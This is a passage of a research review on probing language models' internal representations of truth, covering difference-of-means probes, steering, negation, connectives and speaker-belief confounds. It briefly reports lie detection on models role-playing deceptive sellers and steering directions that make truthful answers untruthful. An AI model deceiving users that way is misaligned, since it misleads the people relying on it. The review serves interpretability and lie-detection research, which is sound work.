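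They tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks that ranged from classifying film reviews to completing stories. Averaged over five of the models, leaving out one that had already been trained on nine of the datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate. The models' direct answers, corrected for a bias towards particular answers, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. On GPT-J, the only one of the six built like current chatbots, the method reached only 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for direct answers.

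A test with misleading prompts gave the best evidence that the probe wasn't just reading the model's answer. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the question-answering model UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy. The probe's accuracy did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). But the models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than the false answers in it.

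The method requires the model to evaluate the truth of a text while processing it, and Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear when models do so. Any other property that a statement has and its negation lacks, such as a speaker's agreement with it, can also satisfy the loss.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe on labelled statements. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. For Llama, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. These averages are slightly too high because the layer was chosen after seeing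 the results, but asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%.

The probe was not simply detecting probable sentences. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter, but the probe scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. The probe did less well on 245 sentences written by OPT. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, and reached 71% only after the researchers used some of these sentences to choose a new threshold. Some labels were debatable. For example, three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

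### Clean datasets and the difference of means

Both kinds of probe had trouble with negated statements, so they may have been detecting something that only correlates with truth. In response, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built cleaner datasets for *The Geometry of Truth* and ran them through the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. Each dataset follows its own template, with statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". They left out ambiguous cases and gave the false statements about cities the same mix of countries as the true ones, so the country's name alone does not indicate whether a statement is true.

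Marks and Tegmark first tested where in the text a model holds information about whether a statement is true. They gave the model "The city of Chicago is in Canada", replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from the same sentence about Toronto, and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling the statement true. The replacement had a strong effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They therefore applied their probes to the hidden state at the full stop that ends the statement.

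Their probe needs no search for the best weights. It takes the average hidden state μ of the true statements and that of the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ_true − μ_false.

A new statement with hidden state *h* gets the score

*s* = θ · (*h* − *m*),

where *m* is the average of the whole training set. The probe classifies the statement as true if *s* is positive.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and that "Paris is in France" is at (4, 3), "Lima is in Peru" at (2, 3), "Paris is in Japan" at (2, 0) and "Lima is in Norway" at (0, 2). The true average is (3, 3) and the false average is (1, 1), so their difference is θ = (2, 2) and their midpoint is *m* = (2, 2). If the new statement "Rome is in Italy" is at (4, 1), its score is 2 × (4 − 2) + 2 × (1 − 2) = 2, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as true. If "Rome is in Peru" is at (1, 2), its score is 2 × (1 − 2) +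 2 × (2 − 2) = −2, so the probe classifies it as false.

Logistic regression, a more common method, looks for the weights that best separate the labelled examples, and these can point in a different direction. If truth moves the hidden state by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), and an unrelated property, such as formality, moves it by *f* along (1, 1), then true statements are at (1 + *f*, *f*) and false ones at (−1 + *f*, *f*). A probe along (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which removes *f* and classifies every statement correctly. But the model represents truth along (1, 0), and the difference of means recovers this direction as long as true and false statements are equally formal on average. Pushing a hidden state along (1, −1) would change formality as well as truth.

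### Three kinds of evidence

Marks and Tegmark began by plotting the hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds, without using labels, the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the top two directions. The researchers had designed each dataset to vary in little besides truth, which makes this separation less surprising. More importantly, different datasets often separated along the same direction, but not always. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model and in the same direction in the 70B model.

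Transfer tests, which train a probe on one dataset and use it to classify another, show how limited this agreement could be. According to accuracies Garg compiled from the paper, a difference-of-means probe trained on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13B model. It had evidently learned something closer to whether the larger number came first than to whether the statement was true. In the 70B model, the same kind of probe was 55% accurate, barely above chance, even though the two datasets lined up in the plots.

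Training on both kinds of comparison helped a lot, and in the two larger models the probes also worked on the Spanish translations with each of three training methods. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations classified 96% of negated translations correctly in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model, while a classifier that Garg trained on the wording alone classified 50% correctly.

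Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting probable text. Among the negated translations, false statements tend to be more probable than true ones (the correlation between probability and truth is −0.89), because a model still assigns high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". They trained new probes to distinguish probable from improbable endings of ordinary, non-factual text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict, so the truth probes must be using something other than probability.

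The third kind of evidence came from intervention. The prompt contained two labelled Spanish translations and a third without a label, and the model had to continue with TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the hidden states at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. In the two-number example, adding (2, 2) to "Rome is in Peru" moves it from (1, 2) to (3, 4), well inside the true region. Let *D* be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The effect on false statements is

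(*D*_false, pushed − *D*_false) / (*D*_true − *D*_false).

If *D* is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises *D* for false statements to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

| Training data for the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
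|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Contrast-Consistent Search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Changing the hidden states along one direction altered the model's answer, which shows, as a probe alone cannot, that later layers respond to something along that direction. The direction came from statements about cities that the model had processed without being asked to judge them, yet it also changed judgments about Spanish words. The direction is therefore unlikely to encode only an instruction to print TRUE.

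The table also shows that a method's accuracy is a poor guide to its causal effect. The three methods classify the translations about equally well, but the difference of means is much better at making the 13B model treat false statements as true.

The last row is a problem for the interpretation because a direction learned from probable and improbable text, which is unreliable for classifying truth, still had an effect of about 0.7 on false statements. This may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations, but Marks and Tegmark regard the result as unexplained. The experiment also changed only labels of TRUE and FALSE. It didn't test whether the altered "fact" would affect a decision about something else, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

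### From one direction to a cone

Some later work suggests that a single direction captures only part of what controls these judgments. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of up to five directions *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ at right angles to one another, such that every mixture

*r* = λ₁*v*₁ + … + λₖ*v*ₖ, with no λ below 0,

controls whether a model accepts a statement as true. Such mixtures form a cone, which in two dimensions is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. They asked five chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

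An optimisation procedure searched for directions that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, removing it had to turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and responses to unrelated instructions had to stay nearly the same. Removing a direction *r* of length 1 means replacing the hidden state *h* with *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*, which has no component along *r*.

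The researchers then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often the mixtures made a truthful answer untruthful. In Qwen 7B the rate was 100% for cones of one to five dimensions, and in Gemma 9B it never fell below 97%. Cones with more dimensions worked less reliably in smaller models. In Gemma 2B, the rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 54% with three and 27% with five.

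In Gemma 9B, the first axis of each cone had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means (1 would mean the same direction). For the other axes, the similarity was zero to about eight decimal places. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01 or 0.02, positive or negative, so the exact zeros probably come from a constraint in the search and are weak evidence about the model.

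A simpler explanation of the main result could be that the directions only make the model more inclined to say "Yes". Such a direction would pass the tests of both adding and removing it, and the check on unrelated instructions might not catch it. When the models were not restricted to two answers, they sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention, so the directions at least affect more than one particular word. The experiment shows that several directions control the answer, but not that each of them represents truth.

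How well a single direction works may also depend on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a single axis in small models and found that the gap between them grew with the share of facts the model could not produce.

### Probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

A model of the world should also distinguish possible events from impossible ones. "Paris is in Japan" is false, but it breaks no law of nature. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of event, such as chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsensical).

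For each pair of categories, the researchers averaged the differences between the hidden states of matched sentences at the full stop, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth. All these vectors came from one dataset, in which the impossible events violate physics. The researchers then tested the vectors on datasets with other kinds of impossible events, such as being born with two wings, or other kinds of nonsense, such as "The laptop bought the teacher".

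In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed the model's own sentence probabilities for every pair of categories. The probabilities were systematically wrong when the nonsensical sentence contained related words, as in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope." Replacing "microscope" with "traveler" makes the sentence merely odd. For the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible events, Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* gives an accuracy of roughly 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

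Below 2 billion parameters, the results were mixed. Four of the six models in that group were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so the threshold may reflect older training as well as size. Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions appeared in the same order across model sizes, across layers, and over the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. The models first separated nonsense from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

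They also tested whether the vectors reflect disagreement between people. They measured how far each sentence lies along three of the vectors, and fitted a regression to predict from these three numbers how people's judgments of the sentence are split. For comparison, they fitted another regression on the model's sentence probabilities. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, with the predicted and actual shares of people who called an event possible.

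| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from hidden states | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The regression was fitted to people's answers about the other events in the dataset, so the match shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict human disagreement. The model might still give different figures if asked. The match also can't show whether the vectors track what is possible or what people think is possible. The two can differ, since staying awake for five days is possible but almost half of the participants said it was not.

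Preliminary steering tests on two models suggest that the vectors affect what a model writes. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fixed the car with a" with phrases such as "new engine", but when steered towards nonsense it produced "smile". Across 30 sentence openings, the continuations were, as expected, more surprising when steered towards impossible sentences than towards improbable ones, and most surprising when steered towards nonsense. However, some continuations were garbled, and damage to the model would also make its text more surprising.

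### Correlates of truth and unused information

A successful probe may detect something that is only correlated with truth, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their simple, uncontroversial statements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a probe for parts of speech may instead detect how common a word is, because the two are correlated.

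A flexible probe can also partly memorise its training labels instead of finding them in the hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this by shuffling the labels, which lowered the probe's accuracy on its training data from 86.4% to 62.5%. The probe could therefore memorise some labels, but not enough to explain its results with the real ones. Testing the probe on a new topic also helps rule out memorisation as the explanation.

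The signal also depends on how a statement is written. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined ten newer models. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. The researchers then added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to sound like Yoda, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. The AUROC fell, generally by more when the altered text was less predictable to the model, although translation lowered it without making the text less predictable. The researchers had trained new probes on the altered statements, so the hidden states must have separated true from false less clearly. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Typos and machine translation can obscure a sentence's meaning, which may explain part of the decline,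 but an unusual word order should not weaken a robust representation of a fact such as Paris being in France.

Even a probe that reads truth may read information the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe finds and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Experiments with this method showed that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the model's task depends on that property.

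Whether a direction that distinguishes true from false statements also affects a model's answers may depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes classified the simplest facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But when *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested pushes along the difference of means an eighth of the way through Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the answers hardly changed. The largest shift in log-odds was 0.063, whereas a shift of 0.69 would double the odds of one answer over the other. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments were separate, but it is consistent with Yu and colleagues' tests, where single directions became effective only about 60% to 75% of the way through the layers.

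## Negation, "and", "or" and statements that need several steps

The truth of "Paris is not in France" depends on the word "not" as well as on where Paris is. A probe that detects truth should therefore give this statement a low score and "Paris is not in Japan" a high one. Sentences with "not", "and" or "or" are a simple way to test whether a truth signal depends on the structure of a sentence or only on which words are associated with each other.

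### Probes that failed on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran this test on Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe. They trained probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on other topics classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On negated statements about companies, it was between 43% and 56%.

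Adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only slightly, to between 53% and 60%. The researchers concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

A probe that detected nothing relevant in negated statements would be right about half the time. These probes were right less often than that, so the feature they detected was informative, but their predictions from it were reversed.

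### One direction for truth and one that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. They approximated the hidden state of a statement as

*h* ≈ μ + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P.

Here μ is the average hidden state of statements of the same kind on the same topic. τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but it points towards the false ones when they contain a negation.

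Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with μ = (0, 0), *t*_G = (2, 0) and *t*_P = (0, 3). A difference-of-means probe trained only on the two affirmative statements below gets the direction (2, 3) − (−2, −3) = (4, 6). A probe trained on all four statements gets (4, 0), because the polarity-sensitive parts cancel.

| Statement | Hidden state | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on both kinds |
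|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements is perfect on them and wrong about every negation. In general it learns the direction 2(*t*_G + *t*_P), so its score for a true negated statement is

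2(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = 2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²).

The probe transfers correctly to negated statements if *t*_G is longer than *t*_P, and does no better than chance if they are equally long. If *t*_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

In the formula, the product τ*p* is 1 exactly when the statement, with any "not" removed, is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore lie on the same side along *t*_P. This direction seems to represent whether the city and the country match, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. A comparison with memorised facts, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks, would produce this kind of signal.

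Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from layer 12 of the chat version of Llama-3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. True and false statements separated along *t*_G with an AUROC of 0.98. On a topic left out of training, *t*_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in five other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", however, separated along *t*_G but not along *t*_P.

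Separating the two directions also helped on text unlike the training statements. Bürger and colleagues had the model play roles such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. A classifier based on *t*_G distinguished lies from truthful replies with 94% accuracy across 104 clear-cut cases, compared with 79% for logistic regression trained on the same simple statements.

### The reversal depends on the layer and the model

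How well a probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones depends on the layer, so results from a single layer are incomplete. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the researchers trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

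The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the hidden states and *t*_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, *t*_G explained more than *t*_P. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage of processing when the model is still combining "not" with the rest of the sentence.

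Probes in early layers must detect whether the city and the country match, because their AUROC on the negated statements is close to 0. These statements all have the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. The researchers' conclusion that early-layer probes mainly capture polarity therefore can't be quite right. The early layers apparently represent whether the sentence would be true without its "not", and later layers account for the negation.

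Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, disagree with Levinstein and Herrmann about why probes fail on negations. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from eight Llama models and tested them on the negations. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics for each of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat versions, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its chat version. In the stronger models, the kind of probe hardly mattered. Bao and colleagues infer that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth and that simple probes find one where it exists.

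The trend is plausible, but they counted a topic as a success whenever the probe's AUROC was above 0.5, even if it was barely better than guessing. They also used only one layer per model, between about a third and two fifths of the way through. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where *t*_G and *t*_P are about equally strong. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how much of the processing of "not" each model has completed by the chosen layer, and a weaker model might just complete it in a later layer.

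### "And" and "or"

Bürger and colleagues also joined the same statements with "and" and "or". Their "and" sentences took the form "It is the case both that … and that …", and each part was true with probability 1/√2 so that half of the combinations were true. Most of their "or" sentences contained two completions of one statement, as in "either that Paris is in France or that it is in Japan". One completion was right in half of these, and neither was right in the rest.

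A truth direction learned only from affirmative and negated statements separated true from false combinations of statements joined by "and" or "or" well. Adding combinations to the training data improved the result only slightly. Bao and colleagues got a similar result when they trained probes on simple statements and tested them on combinations of the same facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe beat chance on every topic with both connectives, and so did the probes for Mistral-7B. They did worse with "or" than with "and" on three topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words). Probes generally performed better on more capable models. The signal depends on training, since probes of a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on simple statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

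These results are weak evidence of logic, because a score that only counted the true parts of a sentence could produce them too. A true "and" sentence has two true parts, while a false one has one or none. A true "or" sentence in these datasets has at least one true part, while a false one has none. Within each dataset, every true sentence therefore has more true parts than any false one, so the count would give a perfect AUROC without taking the connective into account. True and false sentences might even be easier to separate by this score for "and" than for "or", because about a sixth of the false "and" sentences have two false parts, which puts them further from the true ones.

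A better test would compare "Paris is in France and Lima is in Norway" with the same sentence using "or". Both have one true part, but only the "or" sentence is true. None of these experiments makes this comparison directly. Bürger and colleagues come closest with a classifier whose threshold they set on simple statements. It generalised to both kinds of sentence, and better than logistic regression or Contrast-Consistent Search. For this to work, sentences with one true part have to score low with "both … and" and high with "either … or", so the connective probably has some effect on the score.

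Another of their results suggests that the model represents something specific to statements joined by "and" or "or". After they removed *t*_G and *t*_P from the training data, a direction learned from simple statements about cities no longer worked on other topics. When they added "and" statements about cities, the new direction worked on "and" and "or" statements about other topics. The effect was small compared with that of the two main directions.

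### Counting and arithmetic

Adding up true parts doesn't work when the sentence gives an exact number. "Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" is true if two are, but false if one or three are. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes such sentences in a series of tasks that require more and more steps. The table gives examples and shows where in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a probe trained on each task begins to work well.

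| Task | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle |
| One fact with "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle |
| Two facts with "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle |
| Count of two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle |
| Count of five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late |
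| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Late |
| One to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |

Probes were almost perfect on the first four tasks. A list of two cities doesn't require counting, because the model can check whether both cities are in the country, just as it would for an "and" sentence. With five cities, the AUROC of a probe trained on that task fell to about 0.82. Tests with three and four cities showed that nearly all of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three. The need to count seems to cause more of the difficulty than the length of the list.

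Probes also transferred poorly to harder versions of the same task. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.82 was possible. In arithmetic, a probe trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse again on three. Training on two operations did not produce a direction that worked on three, where the AUROC stayed below 0.65.

The truth direction also explains less of the variance in the hidden state as tasks get harder. At layer 25, it explained 17% for statements of one fact and 29% for "and" sentences, but only about 1% for counts of five cities and 0.5% for calculations with three operations. The other three models, which are Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same boundary.

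The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that, by their middle layers, these models have computed truth values for single facts, their negations and some pairs of facts, and represent them in a common form that one probe can read. Truth values for lists of three cities mostly don't appear along the same direction as those for lists of two, though they should if the models had a general procedure for evaluating sentences from their parts.

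The drop has other possible explanations. The harder sentences are longer, and the probes read only linear patterns at the last token, so they could miss an answer that the model stores in another way. The researchers also did not test whether the models could answer these questions. A small model may be unable to finish a calculation with three operations in a single pass, in which case there is no truth value to find. Models often solve such problems by writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, but these probes read the hidden state before the model has written any.

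### Asking the model to judge

In the experiments described so far, the model mostly received statements without any instruction. In the study with the series of tasks, researchers also placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For single facts, negations and "and" sentences, the truth direction found with this instruction was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. Several differently worded instructions led to nearly the same direction.

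Instructing the models to judge the statement improved some kinds of transfer. Without the instruction, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, while one trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly. With it, the one-step probe averaged 1.0 and the two-step probe 0.96. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly helped probes trained on counting. It did not make probes transfer well to the harder factual tasks in any model.

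In this setting, the probe may instead be detecting the answer the model is about to give. At "Answer:", the model's next output is whether the statement is correct, so the hidden state probably already contains that answer. An upcoming "yes" would be represented in much the same way for arithmetic and geography, which would explain the better transfer. Two control experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original one. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a meaningless sentence, "Green table running bright", the direction shifted somewhat, but transfer did not improve in the same way.

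### From representing "not" to answering with it

A model can represent a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right answer and a wrong one. The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of cases when the prompt had no "not" or similar word, but in only 45% to 58% when it did. Adding the negation shifted their preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of cases, but not always far enough for them to prefer it to the wrong one.

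Part of the problem lies in later layers, where some attention components promote words that usually go with the negated term, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that information from most of the prompt no longer reached the last token. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. The models had therefore computed more about the negation than their original answers showed.

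In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues could detect the "not" almost perfectly in the hidden state of the negated phrase by layer 4. At around layer 14, attention passed on something closer to the meaning of the whole phrase. After "not a gas", for example, it promoted "solid". In the chat version of the same model, *t*_G overtakes *t*_P at about the same depth. The prompts differed, so the match is only suggestive, but both results place the combination of "not" with its phrase in the middle layers.

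In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported similar failures in newer models. They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, with one question in each pair negated. For example, one pair asks what is and what is not the capital of a country. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same answer to the negated version for 71% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37% for Gemma 3-27B. When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

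When asked to exclude an answer, the six open models repeated it more often as their confidence in it increased. Yoon and colleagues traced the reason in Gemma 3-12B. In the middle layers, negation shifts the last token's hidden state in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this direction brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Later components then weaken the retrieval of the original answer, strengthen the type of answer required, and promote a default answer of that type, such as Paris for capitals.

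This procedure often gives an acceptable answer, but it isn't logical negation, which would always exclude the original answer. It fails if the original answer has too much support. One attention component reduced its attention to the words that identify the answer (such as "Spain") from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. The procedure also tends to fail when the favourite alternative is the answer the model should avoid.

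Training can reduce this weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to shift its preferences further when it was more confident of the original answer. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on the other five, with little effect on general ability.

Questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" are also strange, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer "What is the capital of Spain?" instead. Judging the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is a different task, so a model could represent that statement as false and still answer "Madrid" to the question.

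## Whether the signal follows the world or the speaker

A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" may be detecting whether the text, the user or a character treats a statement as true, rather than whether it is true. This explanation fits the persona account, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't rule it out with the uncontroversial statements they used. Several later experiments tested cases where the speaker's view differs from the facts.

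### Probes that found a character's opinion

Contrast-Consistent Search, the method of Burns and colleagues, looks for a property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition cannot single out truth. Let *h* be any yes-or-no property of a question, with the value 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text and the "No" text the probabilities

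*p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*.

The probe's two outputs always sum to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0, the best possible value. A probe for the number of letters therefore does as well on this loss as a probe for truth.

The proof doesn't establish which probe training will produce. A linear probe can only detect properties that the hidden states represent linearly, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that training tends to find the most prominent one. They tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt contained a review and a label (positive or negative), followed by either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%), and many of them identified the random word perfectly. Both texts in a pair ended in the same word but had to get opposite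 scores, so these probes must have detected a combination of the word and the label.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation than a representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt contained "Alice thinks it is positive" and later "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probes may only have detected whether the two sentiment words matched.

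A third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The model had to identify the topic of a passage after reading examples in which Alice answered correctly, except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's wrong answer for new passages about companies but were still mostly right about other topics. Two other unsupervised methods usually gave the correct topic even for companies, so a character's implied opinion distracts less than a stated one.

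Adding more logical conditions would probably not solve the problem. A condition on "and" or "or" would exclude the banana probe, but a character's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues also expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups, because doing so helps them predict internet text.

Training on labelled statements helps. In all these experiments, a probe trained with correct labels worked well, so the hidden states still contained the right answer alongside Alice's. But labels rule out a rival property only if it differs from the truth somewhere in the training data.

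### When context should change the score

A probe should sometimes respond to the surrounding text. If a caption says that four children are playing in water, a reader who can't see the picture should become more confident that the children are wet. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probes respond to such premises correctly, using descriptions of pictures that the model could not see and school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. For that question, a premise might say that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis might be that the answer is "December". The prompt called each premise "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe then gave a probability for the hypothesis.

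The table gives average probabilities from difference-of-means probes on Llama-2-7B, which the researchers had trained on hypotheses without premises.

| Context | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No premise (all hypotheses) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Supporting premise, called correct | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Supporting premise, called incorrect | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Premises that contradicted the hypothesis lowered the averages to 0.31 and 0.39. The probes therefore respond to evidence in the right direction, even though their training data contained no premises.

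The last row is harder to judge because, when a prompt denies that New York is in the northern hemisphere, a model can either follow the text or rely on its own knowledge, and Schouten and colleagues treat both as reasonable. For science questions, calling the premise incorrect removed most of its effect, so the signal mainly followed the text. For pictures, the probability was as high when the premise was denied as when it was affirmed, even though a denied premise should give no support because the model has no knowledge of its own to rely on. Training the probes with premises present helped little, with averages of 0.86 for affirmed premises and 0.79 for denied ones. Here the signal seems to reflect the scene the words describe, whether or not the text says the description is right.

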